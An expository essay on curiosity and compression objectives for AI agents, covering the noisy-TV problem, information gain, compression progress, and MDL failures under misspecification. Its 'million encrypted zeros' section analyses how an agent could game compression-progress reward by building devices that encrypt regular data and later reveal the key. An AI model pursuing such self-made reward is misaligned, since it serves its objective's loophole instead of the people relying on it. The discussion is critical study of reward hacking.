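An agent that avoids surprise may settle in a dark room, and the obvious remedy is to reward surprise instead. The reward for each observation is then its code length under the agent's own predictions, so the dark room gives no reward. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent of this kind from 1990. A neural network predicted the agent's next observation, and the agent's reward was proportional to the network's error. The design rested on the assumption that the network would improve wherever its error was high.

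### The noisy television

That assumption fails for anything random. Suppose a television shows one of 256 pictures every second, chosen uniformly at random. Even a perfect predictor needs eight bits per picture, however long it watches. A maze may be more surprising at first, but its layout is fixed, so the reward for exploring it shrinks as the agent learns. Eventually the agent gets more reward from watching the television than from doing anything else.

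*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward. One agent got through more than 11 levels of Mario, and two agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep long rallies going. A further experiment put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The paper concludes that randomness can be a real problem for such agents. It adds that even when the world isn't random, a learner will be just as surprised if it is too weak to find the pattern or can't see enough of its surroundings.

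*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews attempts to fix this. One method predicts only the features of a picture that help identify the agent's action. The agent then ignores a television that changes by itself, but the problem returns if the agent has a remote control, because the picture then depends on its actions. Another method, *random network distillation*, uses a second network with fixed random weights to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and rewards the agent for errors in predicting that list. The correct list for a given picture never changes, so a television with thirty channels stops providing reward once the agent has learned all thirty. Static is harder to learn because the same picture hardly ever comes back.

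According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the aim is to reward an agent only for uncertainty that learning can reduce. Prediction error also includes uncertainty that learning cannot reduce.

### Information gain

Information gain, the expected change in an agent's beliefs, separates them. Let w(ν) be the agent's current belief in hypothesis ν, and let ξ be its overall forecast, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions weighted by those beliefs. Aslanides derives the formula

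expected information gain = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ), summed over all hypotheses ν.

KL divergence counts the extra bits needed when using the wrong code, so the information gain is the average number of extra bits the agent needs because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. When only one hypothesis is left, ξ equals ν and the gain is zero, whether ν predicts a constant or pure noise.

The table compares the expected totals over a thousand observations. In the last two rows, the agent starts with two hypotheses that it considers equally likely.

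| What the agent watches | Surprise, in bits | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A lamp that it knows is always on | 0 | 0 |
| A coin that it knows is fair | 1,000 | 0 |
| A coin with either two heads or two tails | 1 | 1 |
| A coin that lands 90% heads or 90% tails | 470 | 1 |

The one bit in the last two rows is what the agent learns by identifying the coin. The agent identifies the two-headed coin on the first flip. Identifying the 90% coin takes several flips, and the other 469 bits of surprise come from randomness that remains afterward.

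### Agents that want only to know

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which had little reason to use the delusion box, belongs to a family of agents that Laurent Orseau designed. They maximise a measure of knowledge instead of AIXI's reward. The 2011 version maximises surprise, which is the right goal in a deterministic world. If each hypothesis predicts every observation with certainty, the agent can be surprised only because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. In a random world, the same agent gets "hooked on noise", as Aslanides puts it, and prefers a rich enough source of static to everything it could learn elsewhere. In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter replaced surprise with information gain, so that noise no longer attracts the agent.

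Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, point out that the information-seeking agent, unlike AIXI, also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. The 99% dogmatic prior that keeps AIXI pressing left would not stop this agent from pressing right, because it has no reward to lose. Pressing right would give it 0.08 bits of information by revealing whether the prior is correct, while pressing left would give it none. No program can compute the agent's best policy exactly, but Leike and Hutter prove that some program gets ever closer to a nearly optimal one.

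Some of the agent's uncertainty will never go away. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before then can refute.

The larger difficulty is that the agent values every bit of information equally, whatever it is about. Suppose a library has a book of a million random digits that never change. Each possible sequence of digits is a separate hypothesis about the world, so reading the book yields about 3.3 million bits. Finding out whether a mushroom is poisonous yields at most one bit. An agent with time for only one of these will read the book. It places no value on anyone's health, and it protects itself only because it must survive to keep learning. What counts as knowledge also depends on the agent's prior, which in turn depends on the choice of reference machine.

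Lattimore's BayesExp uses information gain only to decide when to explore. It starts a period of exploration whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) instead decides at random whether to explore, with a probability that shrinks to zero as the expected gain does.

### Compression progress

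Schmidhuber's own correction, from 1991, was to reward the predictor's improvements instead of its errors. By 2008 this had become a general principle. The agent stores everything it has ever observed and keeps trying to compress it better. After each improvement, it receives a reward of

C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history),

where C is the number of bits that a compressor needs for the history so far. An alternative version of C adds the logarithm of the running time, so that saving one bit is worth as much as halving the time.

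The old and new compressors have to be compared on the same history. Otherwise an agent could earn rewards by walking into a dark room, where its average code length per observation falls because the observations are simpler. When both compressors encode the same dark-room observations, the old one does as well as the new one, so the agent gets no reward. It also gets none for watching static, because no compressor can shorten it.

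An agent can make compression progress just by thinking, whereas information gain requires new observations. Suppose an agent has stored ten thousand digits of π as if they were random, which takes about 33,000 bits. If it then finds a 1,000-bit program that generates them, it earns a reward of about 32,000 bits without having observed anything new. An ideal Bayesian agent can't make progress this way, because its beliefs already take every consequence of the data into account.

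Schmidhuber uses the principle to explain a range of human behaviour. He calls an observation beautiful to someone if it has a short description given what they already know, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. People therefore don't want to hear a song for the eleventh time in a row, or one so strange that they can't find any pattern in it. Schoenberg's twelve-tone music appeals mostly to listeners who have learned its rules. A scientist looks for experiments whose results a new law will compress, and a comedian connects familiar things in a way that makes them shorter to describe together. When Schmidhuber learned to juggle as an adult, he saw in the mirror that he grinned every time he improved.

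These are mostly anecdotes, as he acknowledges. The best evidence he cites is a 2005 experiment by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, in which a measure of information gain predicted some patterns of human visual attention better than earlier approaches. He proposes testing whether people enjoy a task most while their predictions are improving fastest.

The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a talk by Schmidhuber, objected that people who admire a Jackson Pollock painting admire the painting, not the simple equations that may lie behind it. The objection partly misses the theory, in which the pleasure comes from finding the pattern, not from having the short description. But the theory then has trouble explaining why anyone looks at the painting again.

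In the 2008 paper, curiosity is mainly a way to achieve other goals. Schmidhuber keeps it separate from external rewards and assumes that an agent with a better explanation of its past will solve its other problems sooner. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity could harm the agent.

### A million encrypted zeros

According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, Schmidhuber proposed in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit that compression progress would be the best and most moral goal to give an AI, since it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky objected during the questions that the AI could make much more compression progress by building devices that encrypt a very regular stream of data and later reveal the key.

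Suppose an agent builds a device that picks a 256-bit key at random, uses a cipher to stretch the key into a million random-looking bits, and combines these with a million zeros. Because the agent built the device, its records already contain the cipher, which we assume is a 5,000-bit program. The agent finds no pattern in the device's output and stores it uncompressed. Then the device displays the key.

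| | Bits before the agent uses the key | Bits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's compressor | 1,005,256 | about 5,256 |
| The shortest program | about 5,256 | about 5,256 |

The agent earns a reward of nearly a million bits for discovering that the data is just encrypted zeros. The Kolmogorov complexity of the data was low all along, because a short program containing the key could have printed the whole stream. A compressor with unlimited time would have found that program by trying every key, and would have learned nothing from the display. A real agent can't do this because there are about 10^77 keys. At a billion billion keys per second, trying them all would take 10^59 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The exploit therefore works because the agent's computing power is limited, and only if the cipher can't be broken quickly.

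An ideal information seeker would learn little from such a device. The key is the only thing the seeker doesn't know, so it can learn at most 256 bits, and it would have learned them after the first few hundred bits of the stream.

Whether the trick works repeatedly depends on the compressor. One that reads the whole history before encoding it could learn from the first device to look for a key and decode with it. When the second device reveals its key, the old compressor does as well as the new one, so there is no progress to reward and the agent has to invent another trick. But a network that predicts each observation from the earlier ones always receives the key after the data it was needed to predict. Learning each new key makes another million bits of the history predictable, so the agent is rewarded again.

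Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, discusses a version by Steve Rayhawk, in which the agent watches the output of a pseudorandom number generator and then looks up the seed. Looks points out that much depends on how the agent counts computing time. If time is free, it can store a program that tries every seed until one reproduces the start of the sequence, and learning the seed saves nothing. If C includes the logarithm of the running time, the saving is small. In the example with the zeros, testing 2^256 keys on 256 bits each adds 264 bits to the cost, while a program that already has the key adds only about 20 for printing a million bits. Learning the key is then worth about 244 bits. (In Looks's own calculation, the saving is only the logarithm of the seed's length.)

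Neither answer helps much, because Schmidhuber intends the principle for agents that can't carry out such a search. Looks therefore proposes *weighted* compression progress, which gives no value to progress on pseudorandom sequences and some value to progress on books or faces. He admits that this is less elegant. If the weight depends on what the data turn out to be, an agent could still earn as much reward as before by encrypting a book it has already read. Somebody also has to choose the weights, which means deciding what is worth knowing, and the principle was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

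Looks's other caveat is that humans and many animals discount a reward r that is t days away to roughly r/(1 + t). Someone who discounts this way takes 6 today over 10 tomorrow, which is worth only 5 to them. But if both rewards are ten days further off, they are worth about 0.55 and 0.83, and the same person prefers to wait. Such a person can't be relied on to choose the sequence of discoveries with the highest total, and may skip to the end of a detective story. Looks suggests that people prefer works that reveal their patterns at a controlled pace, even at the expense of some compression progress.

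### Forecasting progress before paying for it

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, May 2026), Schmidhuber's latest paper on the subject, changes the criterion in a way that bears on encryption, though it doesn't mention encryption. It starts from systems that generate their own training data or set their own problems. Such a system has to decide what to work on, but it can measure compression progress only after doing the work. If it can generate a thousand sets of problems and has time to train on ten, it can't try them all to see which ones help. A second model could learn to predict the progress, but each example for it would require a training run, and a problem that was instructive last week may be boring now.

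They therefore define interestingness as *expected future* compression progress, and ask whether the progress so far can predict it. Their main tool is a curve that gives, for each time limit r, the length of the shortest program that prints the data within r steps. At very short limits, the only program fast enough is one that contains the data and copies them out, so the curve starts at the full length of the data. It drops wherever more time allows a shorter program, and it ends at the Kolmogorov complexity. The data consist of the agent's compressed past and a new object. The object may be noise, which never causes a drop, or it may have a pattern of its own. Herrmann and Schmidhuber are most interested in objects that make the past shorter to describe, or that become much shorter to describe given the past.

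Once an agent has followed the curve up to some limit, its chance of seeing another drop depends almost entirely on the *stagnation length*, the distance between the last drop and that limit. The proof counts strings. It measures effort by the complexity of the models the agent has considered, and divides each description into bits for structure and bits for a patternless remainder. Say the best description so far takes 1,000 bits, of which 100 describe structure, and the agent has tried all models of up to 120 bits without a further gain. Strings with the same curve differ only in their patternless bits. About 2^900 strings fit what the agent has seen and allow no further gain, while about 2^880 still have structure to find. If all are equally likely, the chance of another gain is roughly one in a million, and each additional bit of stagnation halves it.

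The estimate ignores factors that can grow as a power of the data's length. For a million-bit string, such a factor could easily cancel twenty bits of stagnation, though not two hundred. The unit of effort is also peculiar, because Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert model complexity into running time using the *busy beaver function*, the longest time a program of a given length can run before halting. This function grows faster than any computable function, so most of the running times in the theorem are physically impossible, as they acknowledge.

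The forecast also depends on where the data come from. The paper compares three priors, and the table applies its formulas to the example with 1,000, 100 and 120 bits.

| Prior | How a string comes about | Chance of another gain | Average gain, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Someone types the string at random | About one in a million | 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | Someone types a program at random, and it prints the string | About 880 times higher | 440 bits |
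| Speed | As above, but with a random time limit typed first | Practically zero | 440 bits |

With the length prior, strings that allow a small saving vastly outnumber those that allow a large one, so the next gain is probably tiny. Solomonoff's algorithmic prior favours strings with short programs strongly enough to make up for this, and expected progress is nearly 200,000 times higher than under the length prior. The speed prior penalises long running times, which at busy-beaver scale makes any improvement on the best compression so far very unlikely.

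The size of earlier gains hardly matters here, though Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that practical systems often choose tasks by how large their latest gains were.

They tested the theory on three simple systems that can in principle run any computation. 2-Tag systems rewrite a string of letters by fixed rules, Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells, and BF is the language that Legg and Veness used to sample environments.

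| System | Longest program | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Rules with 13 symbols in total | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | 25 cells | About 34 million |
| BF | 11 instructions | About 2.3 billion |

Each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. The researchers could draw a curve for any output that several programs printed with different running times. In all three systems, the average remaining progress fell towards zero as the time since the last gain grew, and the algorithmic prior again gave higher estimates of remaining progress than the length prior. The speed prior's estimates were higher than in theory, especially for Rule 110, which has no programs with very short running times.

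The agreement is encouraging because the theorem implies little about ordinary running times. But the programs are tiny (eleven BF instructions amount to about 31 bits), so nothing in the experiment has a long series of discoveries, as a science does. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect that in subjects such as biology or the weather, where each discovery raises new puzzles, the entire record of progress would be a better guide than the date of the last gain. *Position*, an earlier version of the paper (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), puts more stress on this and calls the link between past and future progress highly sensitive to the distribution of objects.

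### Does a forecast rule out the encrypted zeros?

On the ideal curve, the device yields almost no reward, because the curve accounts for the time needed to run a program but ignores the time needed to find it. The program that contains the key and the cipher is short and fast, so the curve of the encrypted stream drops from a million bits to about 5,000 at a very small time limit, before anyone has displayed the key.

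An agent can't see that curve, however. It sees only the descriptions it has found, and for the encrypted stream these stay a million bits long. To apply their results to practical machine learning, Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated system stays close to the ideal curve, but ciphers are designed to prevent this.

A forecast based on stagnation protects an agent that comes across encrypted data by chance, because the stream looks like noise, compression doesn't improve, and the agent soon moves on. But an agent that built the device expects a million bits of progress when the key appears, and is right to. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because the theorem assumes that objects come from one of the three priors and not from an agent that designs them to produce a sudden drop. The paper allows experienced agents to use what they know about different kinds of objects,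 and an agent that has opened one such device knows that this kind yields a lot of progress. The revealed key also belongs to the class that Herrmann and Schmidhuber find most interesting, new objects that make the past much shorter to describe.

So the new criterion doesn't answer the objection and may strengthen it. An agent rewarded only after the fact might never think of building the device, whereas one that searches for the highest expected progress is looking for things like it.

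The OMNI system would probably reject the device, because it uses a language model to judge which tasks a person would find interesting, and few people would want to decode a million zeros. This is Looks's weighting with a language model choosing the weights. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice, but object that a task that teaches a human something may teach a machine nothing, and that a language model can't tell which discoveries it could make itself.

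## When the shortest model that fits the data is wrong

A learner that can't influence its data can't retreat to a dark room or build an encryption device, but it still has to choose a model of the world, and several short models may fit everything it has seen. Suppose the data so far are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. One rule doubles the last number, so the next is 32. Another rule puts n points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line so that no three lines cross at the same point inside the circle, and counts the regions inside. This gives the same numbers for one to five points, but 31 for six.

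The table compares three languages in which each symbol takes four bits. The first has powers and binomial coefficients, so the two rules are written as 2^(n−1) and C(n,4) + C(n,2) + 1. The second adds a symbol for the number of regions, and the third adds another for repeated doubling.

| Language | Doubling | Regions | Odds by program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 20 bits | 36 bits | 65,536 to 1 for 32 |
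| With a symbol for regions | 20 bits | 8 bits | 4,096 to 1 for 31 |
| With symbols for both | 8 bits | 8 bits | Even |

Both rules reproduce the five numbers exactly, so the numbers cannot change these odds. In the third language the two rules are equally long, so a method that keeps only one model must choose between them arbitrarily. Solomonoff's predictor keeps both and needs about one bit to encode the next number, whichever rule predicted it.

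The sixth number settles the question, so the bad language causes only one error here. Unlucky data can also cause an error. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* considers a fair coin that lands the same way every time. "Always tails" describes ten tails in zero bits, while "fair coin" needs ten bits. Both hypotheses have very short programs, so MDL wrongly picks "always tails". Bayes' rule can pick the fair coin if the prior reflects some knowledge of coins. If one coin in a million has two tails, the odds after ten tails are still nearly 1,000 to 1 in favour of a fair coin.

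Short models that fit a lot of data are usually reliable. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* points out that the proofs of this rely on how few short strings there are, rather than on shortness itself. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 2 in 100 trillion chance of fitting 300 examples perfectly by luck. There are only about a million 20-bit rules, so the chance that any rule this bad fits all the examples is at most about 1 in 50 million. A list of a million very long rules would give the same guarantee if someone chose the list before seeing the data. The guarantee fails when the number of candidate rules grows as fast as the chance of a lucky fit shrinks.

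### A wrong model that stays the shortest

*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) proves, with an example, that two-part MDL can keep choosing a poor model however much data it gets. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) uses a simpler version of the example, which we can illustrate with a weather forecast.

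Suppose there is an endless row of instruments, each of which shows "rain" or "dry" every morning. Instrument 0 is right on 80% of days and each of the others on 70%, and their errors are independent. A model is the number of one instrument to trust, and the data given the model are encoded as a list of the days on which that instrument was wrong. Higher instrument numbers take more bits to encode.

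An instrument that is right 70% of the time has about a 1 in 2^515 chance of being right on 1,000 consecutive days. But the row of instruments is endless, and at least one of the first 2^521 almost certainly has a perfect record.

| | Instrument 0 | The lucky instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the instrument's number | 3 | about 540 |
| Bits for its errors | about 717 | 0 |
| Total | about 720 | about 540 |
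| Errors on future days | 20% | 30% |

MDL therefore selects the lucky instrument. That instrument is wrong on about 300 of the next 1,000 days. By then another one, much further along the row, has been right on all 2,000 days. Its total description length is about 1,060 bits, against 1,440 for instrument 0. The learner keeps switching from one lucky instrument to the next, and 30% of its forecasts are wrong.

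The theorem that two-part MDL eventually finds the true model doesn't apply here, because none of the models is true. Each one treats its instrument's errors as pure chance, even though the other instruments reveal them. A forecaster who followed the majority of a hundred 70% instruments would hardly ever be wrong, but no available model combines instruments. Statisticians call such a set of models *misspecified*.

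Bayesian averaging, which combines the forecasts of many instruments, doesn't help in Grünwald and Langford's original construction because the poor instruments' errors fall on the same days. On easy days every poor instrument is right, and on hard days each is wrong slightly more than half the time. The majority is therefore wrong on hard days, and the averaged forecast is about as bad as that of a single poor instrument.

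They also show that if the best available model has an error rate of μ, MDL can end up with any error rate below H(μ)/2, where H(μ) is the entropy of a coin with bias μ. The gap is widest at μ = 20%, where MDL's error rate can come close to 36%. Zhu and Srebro show that the worst-case error rate for two-part MDL is exactly 1 − 2^(−H(μ)).

| Best available model | Grünwald and Langford's limit | Exact worst case |
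|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 23.4% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 36.1% | 39.4% |

According to Zhu and Srebro, earlier work by Naren Manoj and Srebro shows that the last column is also the worst case for a more familiar rule, which always picks the shortest program that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones.

How much this result matters for MDL in practice depends on the codes and the set of models. Grünwald and Langford concede that their proof needs codes that use only about log2 k bits to number the kth model. If the number takes twice as many bits, their argument no longer works when the best model is wrong 20% of the time, but when the best model is wrong 1% of the time, the learner can still be wrong 2% of the time. Giving the best model a shorter code doesn't help, because the result holds for any prior probability of that model below 1. The set of models must also be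 very rich, because with a finite list of instruments, the learner would eventually run out of lucky ones.

Misspecification is hard to avoid because people who build classifiers rarely know how the noise in their data arises. Adding all mixtures of the existing models to the list would make the learner converge, but Grünwald and Langford warn that the mixture with the shortest code may classify worse than the best single model.

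### Charging more for the model

The known remedies make long models more expensive as the data accumulate. One that Grünwald and Langford prove to work chooses the model c with the lowest value of

error rate on the data + √((ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m),

where P(c) is the model's prior probability and m the number of examples. After 1,000 days this comes to 0.27 for instrument 0 and 0.44 for the lucky one, so the learner makes the right choice.

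Zhu and Srebro study a version closer to MDL that multiplies the bits for the model by a weight λ. Ordinary MDL has λ = 1. Any fixed λ above 1 reduces the worst-case error but doesn't remove the problem. With λ = 1/2, the result can be as bad as guessing once the best model is wrong on 11% of examples. If λ grows with the number of examples m, for instance as √m, the learner's error rate approaches that of the best model. With λ = √m, the totals on day 1,000 are about 820 for instrument 0 and 17,000 for the lucky one. But if λ grows so fast that it exceeds 10m, the learner may keep a short, nearly useless model forever.

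The heavier penalty, which provides a guarantee that covers the worst case, also delays the adoption of good models. Suppose a better forecasting model takes 100 bits more than the current one and saves a quarter of a bit per day. Ordinary MDL adopts it after 400 days, but with a weight of √m the learner needs 160,000 days, or more than 400 years.

The remedy also departs from compression, because the lucky instrument does give the shortest description of the past weather. MDL compresses the data correctly here but still produces bad forecasts.

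Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found the same conflict in a much more ordinary problem, fitting a curve to points. Half of their points scatter around the line y = 0, which is the right answer, and the other half lie exactly at the origin. The candidate models are polynomials of up to degree 50, and all of them wrongly assume that the scatter is equally large everywhere. Given 100 points, the Bayesian average of these polynomials is a wavy curve that predicts badly. The same method does very well without the points at the origin, even though those points lie exactly on the correct line.

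Standard Bayes favors the wavy curves because a mixture of them can imitate the uneven scatter. The curves agree at the origin and disagree elsewhere, so together they describe the data in fewer bits than the best single model does. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. Their remedy, SafeBayes, raises the probability of the data in Bayes' rule to a power below 1, which it sets using the data. The power was about 0.4 in this example, so each bit saved on the data counted as only about 0.4 bits. SafeBayes predicted far better than standard Bayes when the models were wrong and hardly worse when they were right. Grünwald and van Ommen add that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who only wants short codes, and that nobody yet knows how often real data cause this problem.

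### The weakest hypothesis

These remedies keep description length but change how much it counts. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) proposes replacing it with *weakness*, and advises that explanations should be "no more specific than necessary". Bennett treats a hypothesis as a set of basic facts that must all hold. Its length is the number of facts, and its weakness is the number of statements in the language that contain all of them. A weak hypothesis is therefore compatible with many cases. "All things are blue crabs" is short but very strong, since it rules out nearly everything.

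The two criteria usually agree, because adding a fact to a hypothesis makes it longer and can only reduce the number of compatible cases. They disagree in the following example, adapted from Bennett's proof. There are six possible cases, each a list of facts, and the learner knows which of the first three are correct.

| Case | Status | Allowed by "z" | Allowed by "j and k" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, j, k, z | Correct | Yes | Yes |
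| e, b, g, d, j, k, z | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| e, b, c, d, k | Incorrect | No | No |
| a, f, c, h, j, k | Unknown | No | Yes |
| e, f, g, h, j, k | Unknown | No | Yes |
| a, f, c, d, j | Unknown | No | No |

Both hypotheses fit what the learner knows. "z" is shorter, but "j and k" is weaker because it allows four cases, while "z" allows two. Bennett proves that if tasks are uniformly distributed, the weakest hypothesis has the best chance of carrying over from a known task to a larger one that contains it.

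The proof depends on how one counts tasks. Bennett considers all eight sets of unknown cases that might turn out to be correct, and counts those that fit inside the hypothesis. Four fit inside "j and k", but only the empty set fits inside "z". This count penalises a hypothesis for ruling out a correct case but not for allowing an incorrect one. Suppose instead that all three unknown cases come up, and each is equally likely to be correct or incorrect. "z" is then right about all three only if none is correct, and "j and k" only if the first two are correct and the third is not. Each has a one in eight chance, so weakness gives no advantage.

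Bennett's definition of a task requires a successful hypothesis to exclude the incorrect cases, so the second count seems more natural. A weak hypothesis regains some advantage if every new situation has a correct answer, since "z" gives no answer for the unknown cases. But that is an assumption about the world, much like a preference for short programs.

Bennett's experiments used binary addition and multiplication, with four bits of input and four of output, which gives 16 correct strings for each operation. A program received some of these strings and had to fill in a missing bit in each of the 16, using either the weakest or the shortest hypothesis that fitted the strings it had received. The table shows how often it got every string right, over 75 to 256 trials per setting.

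| Strings seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. The factor of five compares 5% with 1%, and both rates are too low to measure well. The first row for addition shows no real difference, but with 14 strings the advantage is clear. The gap in partial success is smaller. After 14 strings, the shortest hypothesis recovered 91% of the addition strings on average, and the weakest recovered 98%.

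These are only two tasks, both with very regular answers, and they don't test the assumption that tasks are uniformly distributed. The shortest hypothesis here is the shortest logical formula in one particular language, in which a rule for addition may be long. A language with an instruction for adding could have produced a different result.

An earlier paper, *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022), presents weakness as an objective measure that avoids AIXI's dependence on a reference machine, because the agent's reasoning takes place inside the environment with no interpreter in between. But someone still has to choose the vocabulary of basic facts, which determines how many cases there are to count. If a new fact splits one case into ten, every hypothesis that allows the case becomes weaker. In *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), Bennett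 accepts that simplicity and generalisation often go together. Bennett's explanation is that a system with a limited vocabulary, under pressure to predict well, will come to use its simplest forms for its weakest and most general constraints.

Bennett also speculates that language models make things up because their developers train them to minimise loss, which is code length, rather than to maximise weakness. The arithmetic experiments did not test this, since they involved no neural networks.

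### Predicting orbits without finding the force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to forecast them very accurately. Kepler could also forecast orbits, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned this force law as well.

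To find out, the researchers trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. They then used *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that reproduces given numbers, to find the force law implied by the network's answers. The formulas looked little like Newton's and differed between samples of solar systems. The network behaved as if it had many local rules instead of one law.

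The researchers' general measure, the *inductive bias probe*, works on the same principle. They adapt a trained network to many small invented tasks in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, such as the position on a game board. If the network has learned to represent that state, its answers for new inputs should also depend only on that state. For instance, two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer. In the board game Othello, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. Those moves are all a network needs to predict which move can come next.

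The probe measures what a network does after more training, so a poor result could come partly from that training. The network might represent the state in a form that a small amount of training can't make use of. This matters little in practice to anyone who wants to use the network on new problems, but it weakens the inference that the state is missing.

Code length gives a reason to expect the result. To forecast a planet that moves around one heavy star, Kepler's method needs six numbers, which describe the shape and orientation of the orbit and the planet's place on it. Newton's method also needs six, three for the planet's position and three for its velocity. Replacing ellipses with forces therefore shortens the code for such data by almost nothing, so training a compressor only on simple orbits does little to favor Newton's law. The law shortens the code when the data also include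 moons, falling stones and planets that disturb each other, because one formula then replaces several.

### Do exceptions drive out false models?

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative*, argue the opposite, that pressure to compress leads to causal models in the long run. They reason that a system has to predict to survive in an uncertain world, and has to compress because it can't store everything it has observed. Superficial patterns, they argue, compress data poorly because they accumulate exceptions.

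Their example is the rule that swans are white. The rule saves bits at first, but then come black swans, grey cygnets and albinos, and the learner has to record each one:

length of the superficial model = rule + all exceptions so far.

A model of how genes and evolution produce the colour of feathers is longer to begin with, but according to Dittrich and Kinne it explains the variation, so it doesn't grow:

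length of the causal model = causal structure + its parameters.

Eventually the first total overtakes the second. They think living things face a further pressure, because a brain uses energy for every bit it represents and can't keep maintaining useless patterns. An AI system doesn't face this pressure. They call its agreement with reality "accidental", inherited from texts by people who had to cope with the real world.

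The argument does explain why the description grows when a pattern keeps failing. Suppose one swan in a thousand is black. Recording the exceptions takes about 11 bits per thousand swans, so a causal model that is 5,000 bits longer could give a shorter total description after roughly 440,000 swans. That assumes the model predicts every colour, which a model of feather genetics can't do without data on each bird's genes. The formula for the causal model leaves out the bits needed to record whatever the model fails to predict.

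A shorter rule, "Swans are black in Australia and white elsewhere", might take 30 bits and remove nearly all the exceptions. It describes a correlation between place and colour but no mechanism. A learner with this rule has few exceptions left that could lead it to genetics, and if the correlation held throughout the data, it would have none.

Code length can also be unable to tell a cause from its effect. Suppose two lamps are each on half the time and match on 90% of occasions. Describing the first lamp takes one bit, and describing the second given the first takes 0.47. Starting with the second lamp gives the same total of 1.47 bits, and each description has the same number of parameters. In passive data nothing shows which lamp controls the other, though someone who switched one of them off would soon find out. (With other data, one order can have a shorter description, and some methods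 for discovering causes rely on this.)

The rain instruments are a harder case for Dittrich and Kinne. Exceptions accumulate there, as they describe, and every lucky instrument ends up with a long list of errors. But the learner then switches to another instrument that has made no errors so far, so the shortest model is a poor one at every stage.

Dittrich and Kinne's measure of efficiency raises a separate problem, because it can rank a nearly empty representation above one that predicts far more. It divides the number of bits a representation carries about the future by the number it keeps about the past. A representation that keeps a single, perfectly predictive bit scores 1, while one that keeps 100 bits and predicts 60 scores 0.6. They avoid this in places by comparing systems allowed the same number of bits, and the measure makes sense only with such a condition.

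They acknowledge that parts of the theory lack proof, including how fast exceptions grow for different kinds of pattern. Their evidence comes mainly from earlier work on neural networks and brains, and they propose tests, such as whether more efficient compressors do better on unfamiliar data. The orbit experiment looks like an unusually clean test of this kind, because every path in the data obeyed Newton's law. They could reply that the network hadn't yet compressed well enough. They write that lasting deviations from the link between efficiency and causality would indicate a failure of compression. Unless someone specifies in advance how much compression is enough, they could give that reply whatever the result.

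### Structure for a learner with limited time

Part of the dispute comes from comparing real learners with a shortest description that they could never find or use. Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define description length relative to an observer with a limited amount of computing time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber cite their work as an account of MDL for such observers. Among all programs P that run within the time limit, one takes the program that minimises

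length of P + expected code length of the data under P.

This is two-part MDL with the slow programs removed. The first term of the minimum counts as structure, which Finzi and colleagues call *epiplexity*, and the second as randomness. The encrypted zeros from the previous section, which use a 5,000-bit cipher and a fresh 256-bit key for each stream, show how much both terms depend on the time limit.

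| Data | Observer | Structure, in bits | Randomness, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Any | A few dozen | 0 |
| A million fair coin flips | Any | Almost 0 | 1,000,000 |
| A million encrypted zeros | Can't break the cipher | Almost 0 | 1,000,000 |
| A million encrypted zeros | Has unlimited time | About 5,000 | 256 |

By this definition, an ordinary learner makes no mistake when it treats the encrypted stream as noise.

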